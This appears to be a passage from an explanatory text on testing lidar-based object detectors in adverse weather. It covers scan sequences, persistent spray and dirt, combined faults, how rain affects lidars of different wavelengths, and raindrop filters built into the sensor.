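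**Successive scans** give a detector more information than a single one. A snowflake falling at 1.6 m/s drops 16 cm in the tenth of a second between two scans. At 4 m, the beam in the earlier example is only 12 mm wide, so the flake will usually have left it by the next scan, while a car will be roughly where it was. VoxelNeXt uses five scans and so takes advantage of this, and *Enhancing Lidar-based Object Detection in Adverse Weather using Offset Sequences in Time* (2024) explores using scan sequences specifically for bad weather. A test that alters one scan at a time counts misses that such a system would correct a moment later.

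Some disturbances, such as a plume of spray or dirt on the sensor window, last much longer than one scan. If a simulator hides a car in 20% of scans, at random and independently, the chance of losing it in five scans in a row is 0.03%. If a plume stays in front of the car, the chance could be close to 20%. A tester who alters a whole drive should therefore move snowflakes between scans but keep spray, fog banks and dirt consistent. Reusing one snow pattern for every scan would make the flakes appear to travel with the lidar.

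Several faults often occur together, but the benchmarks apply most alterations one at a time. Suppose a detector needs about 15 points to find a car 50 m away, and the car has 40 in a clear scan. Losing half the beams leaves 20 points, and so does snow that hides half the points, so the detector passes both tests. With both faults at once, only about 10 points remain and the detector misses the car. A tester can check for such failures by combining the faults in the order they affect the light, starting with wet or snowy surfaces, then the air, then the sensor.

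Rain alone degrades lidar data in several ways, and the mix depends on the laser. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compares two lidars on the same drive in heavy rain. Sensors with a wavelength of 905 nanometres tended to record scattered false points from drops and splashes. Those at 1,550 nanometres lost more points and intensity, because water absorbs more of their light, and recorded clusters of false points at close range. A test that used 905-nanometre settings for a 1,550-nanometre sensor would therefore remove too few points and might add too many scattered false ones.

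**Processing inside the sensor** can remove false points before the detector receives them. The Ibeo lidars that Radecki and colleagues used had a built-in raindrop filter. If a pulse produced two returns and the first was weaker or shorter than the second, the sensor treated the first as a raindrop and the second as the object. A simulation without this filter could add false points that the real sensor would discard.

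The filter removed only a small share of the returns from rain and had little effect on snow. The earlier example of a flake 4 m from the sensor suggests why. The flake's return was 37 times as strong as that of the car behind it, so a rule that discards weaker first returns wouldn't remove it unless its echo was also shorter. The same rule could delete a real object, such as a thin branch that returns a weak signal in front of a wall. Newer sensors may use better filters, but testers can't simulate a filter without knowing its rule. If the filter can be turned off, recording the same rainy scene with and without it would show which points it removes.
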